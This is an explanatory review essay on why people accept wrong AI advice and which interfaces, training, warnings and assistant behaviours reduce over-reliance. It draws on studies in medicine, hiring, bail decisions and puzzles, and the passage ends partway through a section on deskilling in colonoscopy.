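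People can also have less incentive to check a machine as it improves. Gérard Cachon, an operations researcher at the Wharton School, argues that as errors become rarer, employees find that careful inspection seldom catches one, so an employer has to offer them stronger incentives to keep doing it. The fact-checkers spent less time on cases where the machine was confident, which fits this argument, although they were reacting to individual confidence figures and not to a machine's long record.

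In medicine, machines can now far outperform doctors on a well-defined task. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a system that makes a diagnosis step by step, asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), it solved 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it solved 80% and the physicians 47%.

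These scores compare physicians with the machine and don't measure how well physicians would do with its advice, but simple arithmetic suggests they would find it hard to improve on the machine's answers. In 100 of the hardest cases, the machine makes 17 errors. If a physician noticed all 17 and solved those cases at the physicians' usual rate of 36%, they would correct about six. They would then do more harm than good if they wrongly overruled more than six of the machine's 83 right answers. The cases the machine gets wrong may well be harder than average for physicians too.

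The gap in ordinary practice is probably smaller. *Better than a Doctor* (Park, 2026), a Korean news report on the study, cites TechCrunch's objection that hospitals would normally send such difficult cases to specialists or a team. The cases were also simulations, and they did not establish whether patients would fare better (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

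### Work that still leaves room for people

People can still improve on a strong machine when they have facts it lacks. Clinical history helped the radiologists because it contained information that wasn't in the X-ray. This advantage lasts only until the machine can get the same information, and the fact-checkers' lead shrank once the machine could also search the web. The advantage should last longest where the facts come from talking to or examining someone and haven't been written down.

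People may also notice different things than machines do. In one of Xu and colleagues' deception tests, participants were better at recognising attempts to manipulate someone, while GPT-5-mini was better at recognising technical threats. Their overall scores were almost identical, at 50 and 49 out of 60. Combining two equally good judges helps more when they make different mistakes than when they fail on the same cases, provided that someone can work out which one to believe.

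People may add more to a machine's work when the task is open-ended. In the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, the results pointed towards people and machines together outperforming either alone on creative tasks, but not on choices between fixed options. But that evidence predates today's models, which may need less help with creative work.

If creative work benefits because it divides naturally, giving people and machines separate parts of other jobs might help too. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned the parts in advance. Those combinations beat the better of the person or machine alone by an average of 0.22, but with just four results this could be chance. The job also has to divide cleanly. Xu and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to break questions into parts and pass those with low confidence to people. This helped with questions about long documents but not with detecting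 deception, because the model produced parts about the topic of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

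## Why people accept wrong advice

### Accepting an answer without checking it

The simplest explanation for why people accept a wrong answer is that they never checked it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) define "cognitive surrender" as adopting a machine's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from delegating part of a task while still thinking about the whole, as people do with a calculator.

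Their three experiments used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants had seven puzzles to solve and could usually open a chat window with GPT-4o. Hidden instructions randomly made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. Participants could ignore the chatbot and typed in their own final answers.

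The first experiment had 359 participants, a third of whom had no chatbot.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, with the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, with a wrong answer | 31.5% |

Access to right answers raised accuracy by about 25 points, and access to wrong ones lowered it by about 14. These figures include the nearly half of puzzles on which participants never opened the chat. When they did open it, they followed 93% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones.

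The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves. Participants consulted it on 53% of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer, so a 14-point drop across all of those puzzles means it turned about 27 correct answers into wrong ones per 100 consultations. Most of the other participants who gave the wrong answer would probably have been wrong anyway.

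The rate at which people follow wrong advice can't show how carefully they thought. Across Shaw and Nave's three experiments, participants who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong adopted its answer 73% of the time. Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender, including those where the participant had already arrived at the same wrong answer.

The third experiment provides better evidence that people weren't trying hard. Half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery each time they answered correctly. They were also told after each puzzle whether they had been right. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without rewards or feedback, and followed slightly more of its right answers. Many participants could therefore catch these errors when they had a reason to. The experiment doesn't show whether the money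 or the feedback made the difference, and even with both, participants followed more than half of the wrong answers.

Time pressure mainly made it harder for participants to find the right answer, with or without advice, and did not make them noticeably more willing to follow the chatbot. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit cut accuracy on puzzles without the chatbot from 47% to 33%. Under the same limit, regular users of the chatbot still got 71% right when its answers were correct, but only 12% when its answers were wrong.

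### Was it reasonable to trust the chatbot?

Accepting a wrong answer from a usually reliable adviser can be reasonable, and Shaw and Nave acknowledge that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". They chose how often the chatbot erred in their study, and participants who knew it from ordinary use had no reason to expect it to get half of these puzzles wrong.

Whether checking is worthwhile depends on that error rate:

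expected gain from checking = chance that the answer is wrong × chance of catching the error × value of a right answer

Not counting the lottery, a participant who catches every error would gain an average of 10 cents per puzzle by checking a chatbot that is wrong half the time. If the chatbot is wrong only 1% of the time, checking is worth 0.2 cents per puzzle, and few people would do mental arithmetic for so little.

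Even the sabotaged chatbot was useful on average. In the first experiment, participants with access to it got about 51% of the puzzles right, compared with 46% for those without. If they had behaved the same way at other error rates, access would have helped as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. The unrewarded group in the third experiment gained a similar amount, scoring 50% with the chatbot and 42% on a puzzle without it.

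The argument is weaker for people who were trying. With rewards and feedback, participants solved 64% of the puzzles without the chatbot and 63% with it. They were better at these puzzles than the chatbot, and the feedback gave them some chance to notice this, yet they still followed 58% of its wrong answers. Each participant probably saw only a few wrong answers, though, so they had little to learn from.

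People's confidence is harder to justify. In the first experiment, participants with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without it. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, participants rated each answer separately and were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. Trusting an adviser to save effort is reasonable, but people who do so should remember that the answer might be wrong.

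### Training and expertise

Doctors have professional knowledge and a habit of questioning evidence, so one might expect them to accept wrong advice less often than puzzle-solvers in a paid experiment, who have little at stake and no special training.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary medical references. Half of the doctors got the model's unaltered recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of each group chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

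| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

Both adjusted differences, which come from a statistical model, are too large to attribute to chance, despite the small number of doctors. The scores average all six cases, including three with no planted errors. If the doctors did equally well on those three, the raw gap in correct first-choice diagnoses on the other three was about 29 points.

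However, no group worked without AI advice. The gap therefore combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit that the other doctors got from right advice, and we can't tell how much of it is harm. There was also no untrained group, so the course may have helped. The result shows only that 20 hours of training is not enough to make doctors immune. (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 trained doctors, tested a further remedy.)

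People with experience in a task seem somewhat less likely to accept wrong advice about it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

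| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so experience helped only when it was wrong. Even then, the most experienced radiologists misclassified more than half of the mammograms. Real systems may well be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, so these figures are of little use for estimating how many errors radiologists would make in a hospital.

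### When checking is not worth the effort

Someone who could find an error may still decide that looking for it isn't worth the time. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, as Cachon does, that this becomes more likely as machines improve. In Dell'Acqua's model, a person either follows the machine or makes the effort to find the right answer with certainty. If that effort cancels out a tenth of the value of a right decision, checking is worthwhile only when the machine has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. With a more accurate machine, the person checks fewer cases and misses any errors in the rest. A better machine can therefore make the person and machine together less accurate, unless it is close to perfect.

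To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications described real people who had taken a numeracy test for an international survey, so the right decisions were known. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They received either no advice or advice that was right 75%, 85% or 100% of the time, and those with advice knew roughly how accurate it was. The results cover the last 32 applications, which followed a practice period with feedback.

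| Accuracy of the advice | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 20 seconds | 72.3% |
| 75% | 30 seconds | 75.4% |
| 85% | 19 seconds | 74.4% |
| 100% | 19 seconds | 84.8% |

Recruiters whose advice was 85% accurate spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those whose advice was 75% accurate, a clear difference. But they spent about as long as recruiters who had no advice. The difference is therefore better explained by the weaker advice making recruiters look harder than by the better advice making them less attentive.

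The effect on recruiters' decisions is much less certain. The one-point gap in accuracy between the two groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The group with weaker advice did better on a second measure that also accounted for recruiters' confidence in each decision, but that result was borderline (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustments).

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws the opposite lesson from the same figures. Recruiters with the 85% advice would have been right 85% of the time if they had simply accepted it, but they overrode it often enough to lower their accuracy to about 74%. Recruiters with the 75% advice spent an extra ten seconds on each application and did no better than the advice itself. Collins concludes that for simple prediction tasks like this one, employers should remove people from the process rather than try to keep them alert.

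Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The instructions described the better tool as performing "very well" and the weaker one "well", and differed in several other phrases, so recruiters may have responded to the wording rather than the accuracy figures. He is more optimistic about the finding on time and effort.

Collins has the stronger argument about accuracy. Dell'Acqua's model assumes that a person who makes an effort always finds the right answer, but recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time. Extra attention from such recruiters can't be expected to improve on advice that is right 85% of the time, unless they notice things the machine misses. Dell'Acqua's concern applies better to work where a careful person can catch most errors, such as checking whether the court cases cited in a legal brief exist.

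### Overestimating a better machine

A person who checks less because the machine is good may be making sensible use of their time. The danger is greater if they think the machine is better than it is. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker with a fixed number of hours to spend on projects. Each project takes t₀ hours to set up. The machine then attempts it, and the worker spends t hours checking and correcting the result. The chance that the project succeeds is

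1 − e^(−αs − t)

where s is the size of the AI system and α is how well size translates into success at this kind of work. The worker knows s but has to guess α, and chooses t to complete as many successful projects as possible. More checking makes each project likelier to succeed but leaves time for fewer of them.

Suppose the worker has 100 hours, setting up a project takes one hour, and an hour of checking would fix 63% of failures. The worker believes that α is twice its true value. Working through the model gives these results:

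| | Checking per project | Projects attempted | Share that succeed | Successful projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 1.15 hours | 47 | 68% | 31.8 |
| Machine succeeds 14% of the time alone, worker believes 26% | 0.69 hours | 59 | 57% | 33.6 |
| Machine succeeds 29% of the time alone, worker believes 50% | none | 100 | 29% | 29.3 |
| Same machine, judged correctly | 0.61 hours | 62 | 62% | 38.2 |

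The weaker machine helps a little, even though the worker overestimates it. The stronger one leads the worker to stop checking altogether, and output falls below what the worker would have produced alone. If the worker had judged the stronger machine correctly, it would have raised output by a fifth. Once the worker has stopped checking, further improvements in the machine raise output again, because checking can't fall any further.

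If the worker instead underestimates the machine, a better machine always raises output, though more slowly than it should. Qi and Wang also prove that a worker who judges the machine correctly always gains from a better one. In Dell'Acqua's model, people also know how good the machine is, but a better machine can still make the person and machine together less accurate. The results differ because Dell'Acqua counts only accuracy, while Qi and Wang also count the extra projects that a worker completes in the time saved.

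Qi and Wang's result is mathematical and doesn't show how often people overestimate machines by this much. A worker who saw 71% of projects fail would presumably start checking again. Qi and Wang reply that such beliefs can persist because a system's performance varies from task to task, new versions appear every few months, and people who override a machine may never learn whether it was right. The first two reasons apply to both optimists and sceptics, but the third applies mainly to sceptics, since people who follow a machine often find out when it fails.

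### Sharing the blame

People may also follow advice they doubt because a mistake has milder consequences for them if someone else recommended it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies a change in Kentucky law that makes it possible to separate this motive from the information in a prediction.

Before June 2011, court officers in Kentucky could tell a judge over the telephone whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk of misconduct as low, moderate or high. A law that took effect that month left the ratings unchanged but recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring them to put up money. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

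After the change, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%. There was no such rise among high-risk defendants. If judges used recommendations only as information, the change should have had no effect, because a judge who already knew that a defendant's risk was moderate learned nothing new from it.

Part of the increase may have occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk rating. Albright estimates that they already used it in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, the recommendation itself made lenient decisions 30–40% more common for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had none of the algorithm's risk factors. A judge could see without a rating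 that these defendants were low-risk.

Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the blame judges would face if a released defendant committed a crime. In a simplified version of Albright's model, a judge must choose between jail and release. Jailing someone causes the judge 1 unit of trouble, and releasing someone who then commits a crime causes 10. The judge therefore releases only defendants whose risk of committing a crime is below 10%. If a recommendation to release reduces the blame for a crime, so that it causes only 5 units of trouble, the judge will release anyone whose risk is below 20%, without changing their estimate of anyone's risk.

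Albright did not measure blame, and other explanations would also fit. Judges may have felt obliged to respect the legislature's wishes, or preferred not to give a reason for disagreeing. Some anecdotes support the liability account. Judges in New York City have said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to, and a school therapist described how hard it would be to let a child go after a tool had rated the child high-risk.

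The Kentucky study doesn't show that the recommendations were wrong, and the judges may have been too harsh before. But the wish to avoid blame would lead people to follow bad advice just as readily. Unlike the other causes, it can lead them to follow advice they know is probably wrong. Better training or more time to check wouldn't help in that case, though a fairer way of assigning blame might.

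### Ignoring good advice and accepting bad

All of these causes can make people follow machines too readily, yet many experiments have found that people give advice too little weight. Both can be true, partly because people often either adopt advice entirely or ignore it. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants never opened the chat on 46% of the puzzles for which the chatbot had the right answer, but when they did open it, they accepted four in five of its wrong answers. Counting the puzzles on which they never opened the chat, they followed the chatbot on about 50% of the puzzles where it was right and 42% of those where it was wrong.

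Professionals who see every recommendation can also reject too many. Dell'Acqua's recruiters overrode about 15% of the perfect recommendations, although their instructions said they were correct more than 99% of the time. More experienced recruiters gained less from the perfect recommendations, perhaps because they trusted themselves more, though the difference could be due to chance.

People who consider every piece of advice but give it too little weight can also both accept wrong advice and reject correct advice. Suppose someone judging whether statements are true gives a machine's evidence a quarter of the weight it deserves. They think a true statement is 55% likely to be true, and the machine puts the chance at 20%. The machine's evidence lowers their estimate to 46%, so they switch from the right answer to the wrong one. They think a second statement, which is false, is 75% likely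 to be true, and the machine puts the chance at 10%. Their estimate falls only to 63%, so they keep their wrong answer. If they had given the evidence its full weight, their estimate would have fallen to 25% and they would have switched.

Giving an algorithm's advice more weight can keep people from rejecting right advice, but it doesn't stop them from accepting wrong advice. Giving it less weight might help with that, but people would then reject right advice more often. People accept wrong advice mostly when they are unsure and reject right advice mostly when they are sure, so this pattern does little harm if their confidence is a good guide to their accuracy. Confidence is often a poor guide, as it was for the overconfident fact-checkers who used GPT-4o.

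A machine's confidence may not help people recognize wrong advice if it is as high for wrong answers as for right ones, as GPT-5-mini's often was. Someone who is unsure of the answer and reads a confident explanation then has little to judge it by except the machine's general record. If that record is good, accepting the answer is usually the right choice.

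## What reduces over-reliance: interfaces, training and the behaviour of AI assistants

Someone who can judge a machine's answer only by its general record will accept most of its mistakes. A good remedy helps people tell those mistakes from right answers. One that merely makes them warier also leads them to reject good advice, which may cost more than it saves. In a yes/no task:

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × rise in rejection of wrong advice − p × rise in rejection of right advice

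Suppose a warning makes people reject wrong advice 20 percentage points more often and right advice 5 points more often. Accuracy rises by 5 points if the machine is right 60% of the time, but falls by 2.5 points if it is right 90% of the time, even though people accept fewer of its errors.

### Explanations

Early experiments gave little support to the hope that explanations would help people spot an AI's bad answers by showing the bad reasons behind them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled 11 comparisons between people who saw only an AI's answer and people who also saw an explanation. Explanations improved performance by an average of 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.30, so the true average could be zero. Results also varied enough that explanations might help noticeably in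 one setting and do harm in another.

The used-car experiment suggests why the average is so small. Explanations raised acceptance of the system's correct verdicts from 69.9% to 74.6%, while rejection of its wrong ones fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change that could be due to chance. Accuracy rose only because people agreed more often with a system that was usually right. Mishra and colleagues point out that the explanations described how the system reached its verdict but added no evidence about the car. A buyer who reads that low mileage justifies the price learns which factor the system used, but still has no independent way to check the price.

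*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* found a similar pattern in cases where the AI's suggestion differed from a person's first choice. With *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) splitting its participants by their experience of AI, the figures for written explanations were:

| | Switched to a right suggestion | Switched to a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| No experience of AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
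| Some experience of AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |

The inexperienced group could barely tell good suggestions from bad. The experienced group did better, but also turned down almost half of the right suggestions. In a task with two options, people who behaved like the inexperienced group would score higher than people who behaved like the experienced group if the suggestion was right in more than about 59% of disagreements.

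Showing people the underlying evidence may affect reliance differently from showing them the AI's explanations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who used the explanations more often also reported relying on the AI more, whereas those who used the evidence reported relying on it less. These are correlations, and people who already distrust a system may be more likely to look at the evidence.

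A trial with radiologists provides the best evidence that explanations help. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone, while others received GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those working alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, gave no clear benefit.

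Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. That is plausible, because a radiologist can check each step against the scan, while a used-car buyer usually can't check a price that way. But GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a bare answer (75%), so some of the 7.2 points may have come from following better advice. The advantage over the bare answer was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the radiologists' backgrounds (p = 0.08).

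### Making people think before they see the advice

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, is to design an interface so that people have to think about a case before they can accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, tested three versions. One required people to answer before they saw the AI's advice and then let them revise their answer. Another hid the advice until they clicked a button, and a third made them wait 30 seconds for it.

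The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to remove in order to cut carbohydrates, then picked a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of cases. The table shows results for the choice of ingredient to remove. The last row is calculated from the two rows above it.

| | No advice | Advice and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
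|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct when the advice was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

Forcing cut the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%, but people who never saw the wrong advice still did far better on the same meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people with forcing made somewhat less use of good advice. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, forcing would have lowered their accuracy from about 66% to 63%.

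Cognitive forcing did not significantly reduce over-reliance when measured on the complete decision, including the replacement. Participants also found the forcing interfaces more complex. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the versions that reduce over-reliance most also tend to frustrate people most.

When an AI performs well, answering before seeing its analysis may have no advantage. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 customised for discussing diagnoses. Some saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and others gave theirs first. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources alone, 82% when they answered first and 85% when the AI did. The AI alone scored 87%. The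 three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but on final diagnoses and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9 points better, a statistically significant difference.

When physicians answered first, their answers also seem to have influenced GPT-4. It was supposed to analyse the case independently, but the physicians' answers went into the same conversation as the case. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, and 3% of the time when GPT-4 had gone first. A second opinion is little use for catching errors if it repeats the first, so a designer could have the machine finish its analysis before it receives the physician's.

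### Choosing when to help

Both explanations and forcing treat every case alike. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues at Harvard later built a system that chooses how to help with each decision (*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). It can give a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, advice on request, or no help.

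The task was to choose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person with particular goals and health problems. The researchers first recorded how 142 people responded to the different kinds of help. An algorithm then learned from these records which kind earned the most reward in each situation, where

reward = (1 − λ) × current answer is right + λ × later unaided answer is right

The system optimized only for accuracy when λ = 0 and only for people's learning when λ = 1. It also used each person's record so far and how much they said they enjoyed demanding thought.

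Buçinca and colleagues tested the two versions in experiments with 316 and 964 people. The accuracy version beat a system that always gave a recommendation and an explanation, both for people who enjoyed thinking and for those who didn't. In the second experiment, people who enjoyed thinking less achieved synergy, scoring 77% with this version against 73% for the machine alone.

The learning version was much less successful. It produced better unaided answers than the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only among people who didn't much enjoy thinking. Even they learned no more than people who always got a recommendation and an explanation. The accuracy version may therefore have held their learning back by so often giving them nothing. In the second experiment neither version had a clear advantage for learning, though people had fewer assisted questions to learn from. (Trials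 of AI tutors that give hints instead of answers test learning more directly.)

The accuracy result has a serious limitation because the researchers gave the system information about whether each recommendation was right. A summary by Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, instead describes the system as considering the AI model's confidence. In the experiments, the system learned to withhold wrong recommendations or show them only on request. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a system to have information about whether a recommendation is right. With only two options, such a system could replace any wrong recommendation with the other option. The experiments show how much people gain when someone removes bad advice, but a real system would first have to identify it.

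The results also cast doubt on the idea that people over-rely only because they don't think. Among participants who enjoyed thinking less, those given only explanations learned more than those also given recommendations, but followed the machine's errors more often. The explanations for wrong answers were true but irrelevant. For example, someone who wanted to become more flexible might be told that running would push them to their maximum intensity. A person can think about this explanation, learn something from it and still choose the wrong exercise.

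Flagging a case without recommending anything avoids giving a wrong answer, but gives less help when the machine is right. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues had about 300 chess players play some games with the best move revealed at critical moments, some with only an alert that the moment was critical, and some with no help. Revealing the move helped more at that moment, but players then made more mistakes on later moves, whereas alerts led to stronger play afterwards. Strong players got over 70% of the benefit of a revealed move from an alert alone, while weaker players got less.

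A system can also remove the worst options and let the person choose among the rest. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2026) reports that experts using earlier systems that controlled their choices this way classified more accurately than either the experts or the machine alone. The experts don't need to judge when to defer, because the system determines how much they decide. However, if the system removes the right answer by mistake, they can't choose it.

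### Training, feedback and a traffic light

Doctors who took a 20-hour training course before the 2025 trial in Pakistan could still be misled by wrong advice. Feedback and rewards look more promising than training. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, they doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected without making them reject more right ones. Few remedies have done both. But feedback is often hard to provide because many professionals, including doctors, often don't learn whether a particular decision was right.

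The researchers who ran the 2025 trial have since tested a warning that works without feedback. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three cases. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a confidence score and a traffic-light signal.

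The system averaged confidence ratings from three models, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the trial's registered rules, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that the combined warnings helped under these conditions, though the trial didn't test the accuracy figure and the traffic light separately.

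The overall score can't show whether the warnings also made physicians reject good advice. Half of the recommendations in the trial were flawed, which favours any warning. The hypothetical warning at the start of this section adds 20 points to rejection of wrong advice and 5 to rejection of right advice. It would raise accuracy by 7.5 points if half the advice were wrong, almost exactly the gain in the trial, but lower it by 2.5 points if 10% were wrong. The physicians may have been better at telling right advice from wrong than this example assumes, but a trial with realistic error rates would be needed to establish that.

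The light may also work less well on a model's own mistakes. GPT-5.1 was one of the three raters, and it might notice an error that a researcher had inserted into its text yet give high marks to an error it had made itself. Using ratings from different companies' models reduces this risk only if those models don't make the same mistakes. How useful even a good signal is also depends on the user. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) notes that people often struggle to decide when to trust a prediction from its stated confidence alone.

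### Machines that sometimes give no advice

A machine can prevent people from following a doubtful answer by withholding it. Suppose a machine would be right in 900 of 1,000 cases, but withholds its answers in the 100 cases where its confidence is lowest, half of which it would have got wrong. The answers it still gives are right 94% of the time. If people would otherwise have followed the machine, withholding those answers raises overall accuracy when they get more than 50 of the 100 cases right by themselves.

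Withholding some advice might also change how people treat the advice they do receive. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions. Some participants received AI advice on every decision. The rest received none on two of the decisions, and had been told beforehand that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help. The researchers then measured how often people switched to the AI's suggestion on the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

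| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The self-rated experts became more receptive to advice. When they received it constantly, they accepted less of it as the session went on, and abstention seems to have prevented this decline. They also reported less mental effort, which may explain part of the effect. The drop among everyone else could be due to chance.

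The experiment shows that abstention can reduce under-reliance among people who think they know the subject. It didn't test whether abstention reduces over-reliance, since all the advice was sound and the AI withheld it at random. If an AI withheld advice it flagged as probably wrong, the same receptiveness could make experts more likely to accept the errors it missed.

### What developers ask of their assistants

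An ordinary chatbot has no traffic-light signal to show how reliable its answers are, so users have to judge from the wording. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have published documents describing how their assistants should behave. Both documents address reliance, but with different emphases.

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 treats reliance on an AI as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, but someone who has said they want to improve needs a different kind of help. The constitution compares well-founded trust in an AI to trust in a good doctor or an encyclopedia. Such trust makes sense only if the source is reliable and the trust responds to how reliable it is. The constitution also asks Claude to encourage independent thinking and to express neither more nor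 less confidence than it has.

The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec treated dependence mainly as an emotional matter. It said the assistant should support users' ties with other people and not encourage isolation or emotional reliance. It also said the assistant should help users make their own decisions. It was more specific about uncertainty than Anthropic's document, and ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under this ranking, hedging is a drawback when the answer is right.

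These documents describe what developers want their models to do and are not evidence of what the models do. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers mostly optimise AI systems to give an answer even when it is unlikely to be correct. They also cite a 2024 study in which people looking up information over-relied less on an AI that expressed uncertainty in the first person. Users tend to dislike outright refusals, which gives developers a commercial reason to avoid them.

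Hedging helps when the model hedges mainly on answers that are wrong. Suppose an assistant gets 900 of 1,000 yes/no questions right and hedges on 100, and users reject every hedged answer. If 60 of the hedged answers are wrong, users correct 60 errors and lose 40 right answers. If the hedges are unrelated to accuracy, users correct only about ten errors and lose 90 right answers. GPT-5-mini came close to the second case on Xu and colleagues' deception questions.

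## Does relying on machines wear skills away?

Most of these remedies depend on people being able to recognise a wrong answer when prompted to check. Participants in the experiments had gained that ability through earlier practice. Someone who follows a machine's recommendations every working day might gradually lose it, or never develop it.

Deskilling means losing the ability to do a task unaided after relying on a machine for it. The word often also covers two other problems. A trainee who has always had the machine may never have learned the task, and an expert who can still do it may stop making the effort, even when the machine is off. People with any of these problems would do badly on a test without the machine, but they need different help. An expert who stopped trying can start again immediately, one who lost the skill needs practice, and a trainee needs a teacher who still has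 the skill.

### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marks possible polyps on the screen as the doctor works. The centres used it only on some days, so the 19 doctors in the study still did some colonoscopies without it. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

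| | Colonoscopies | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, on days without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, on days with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

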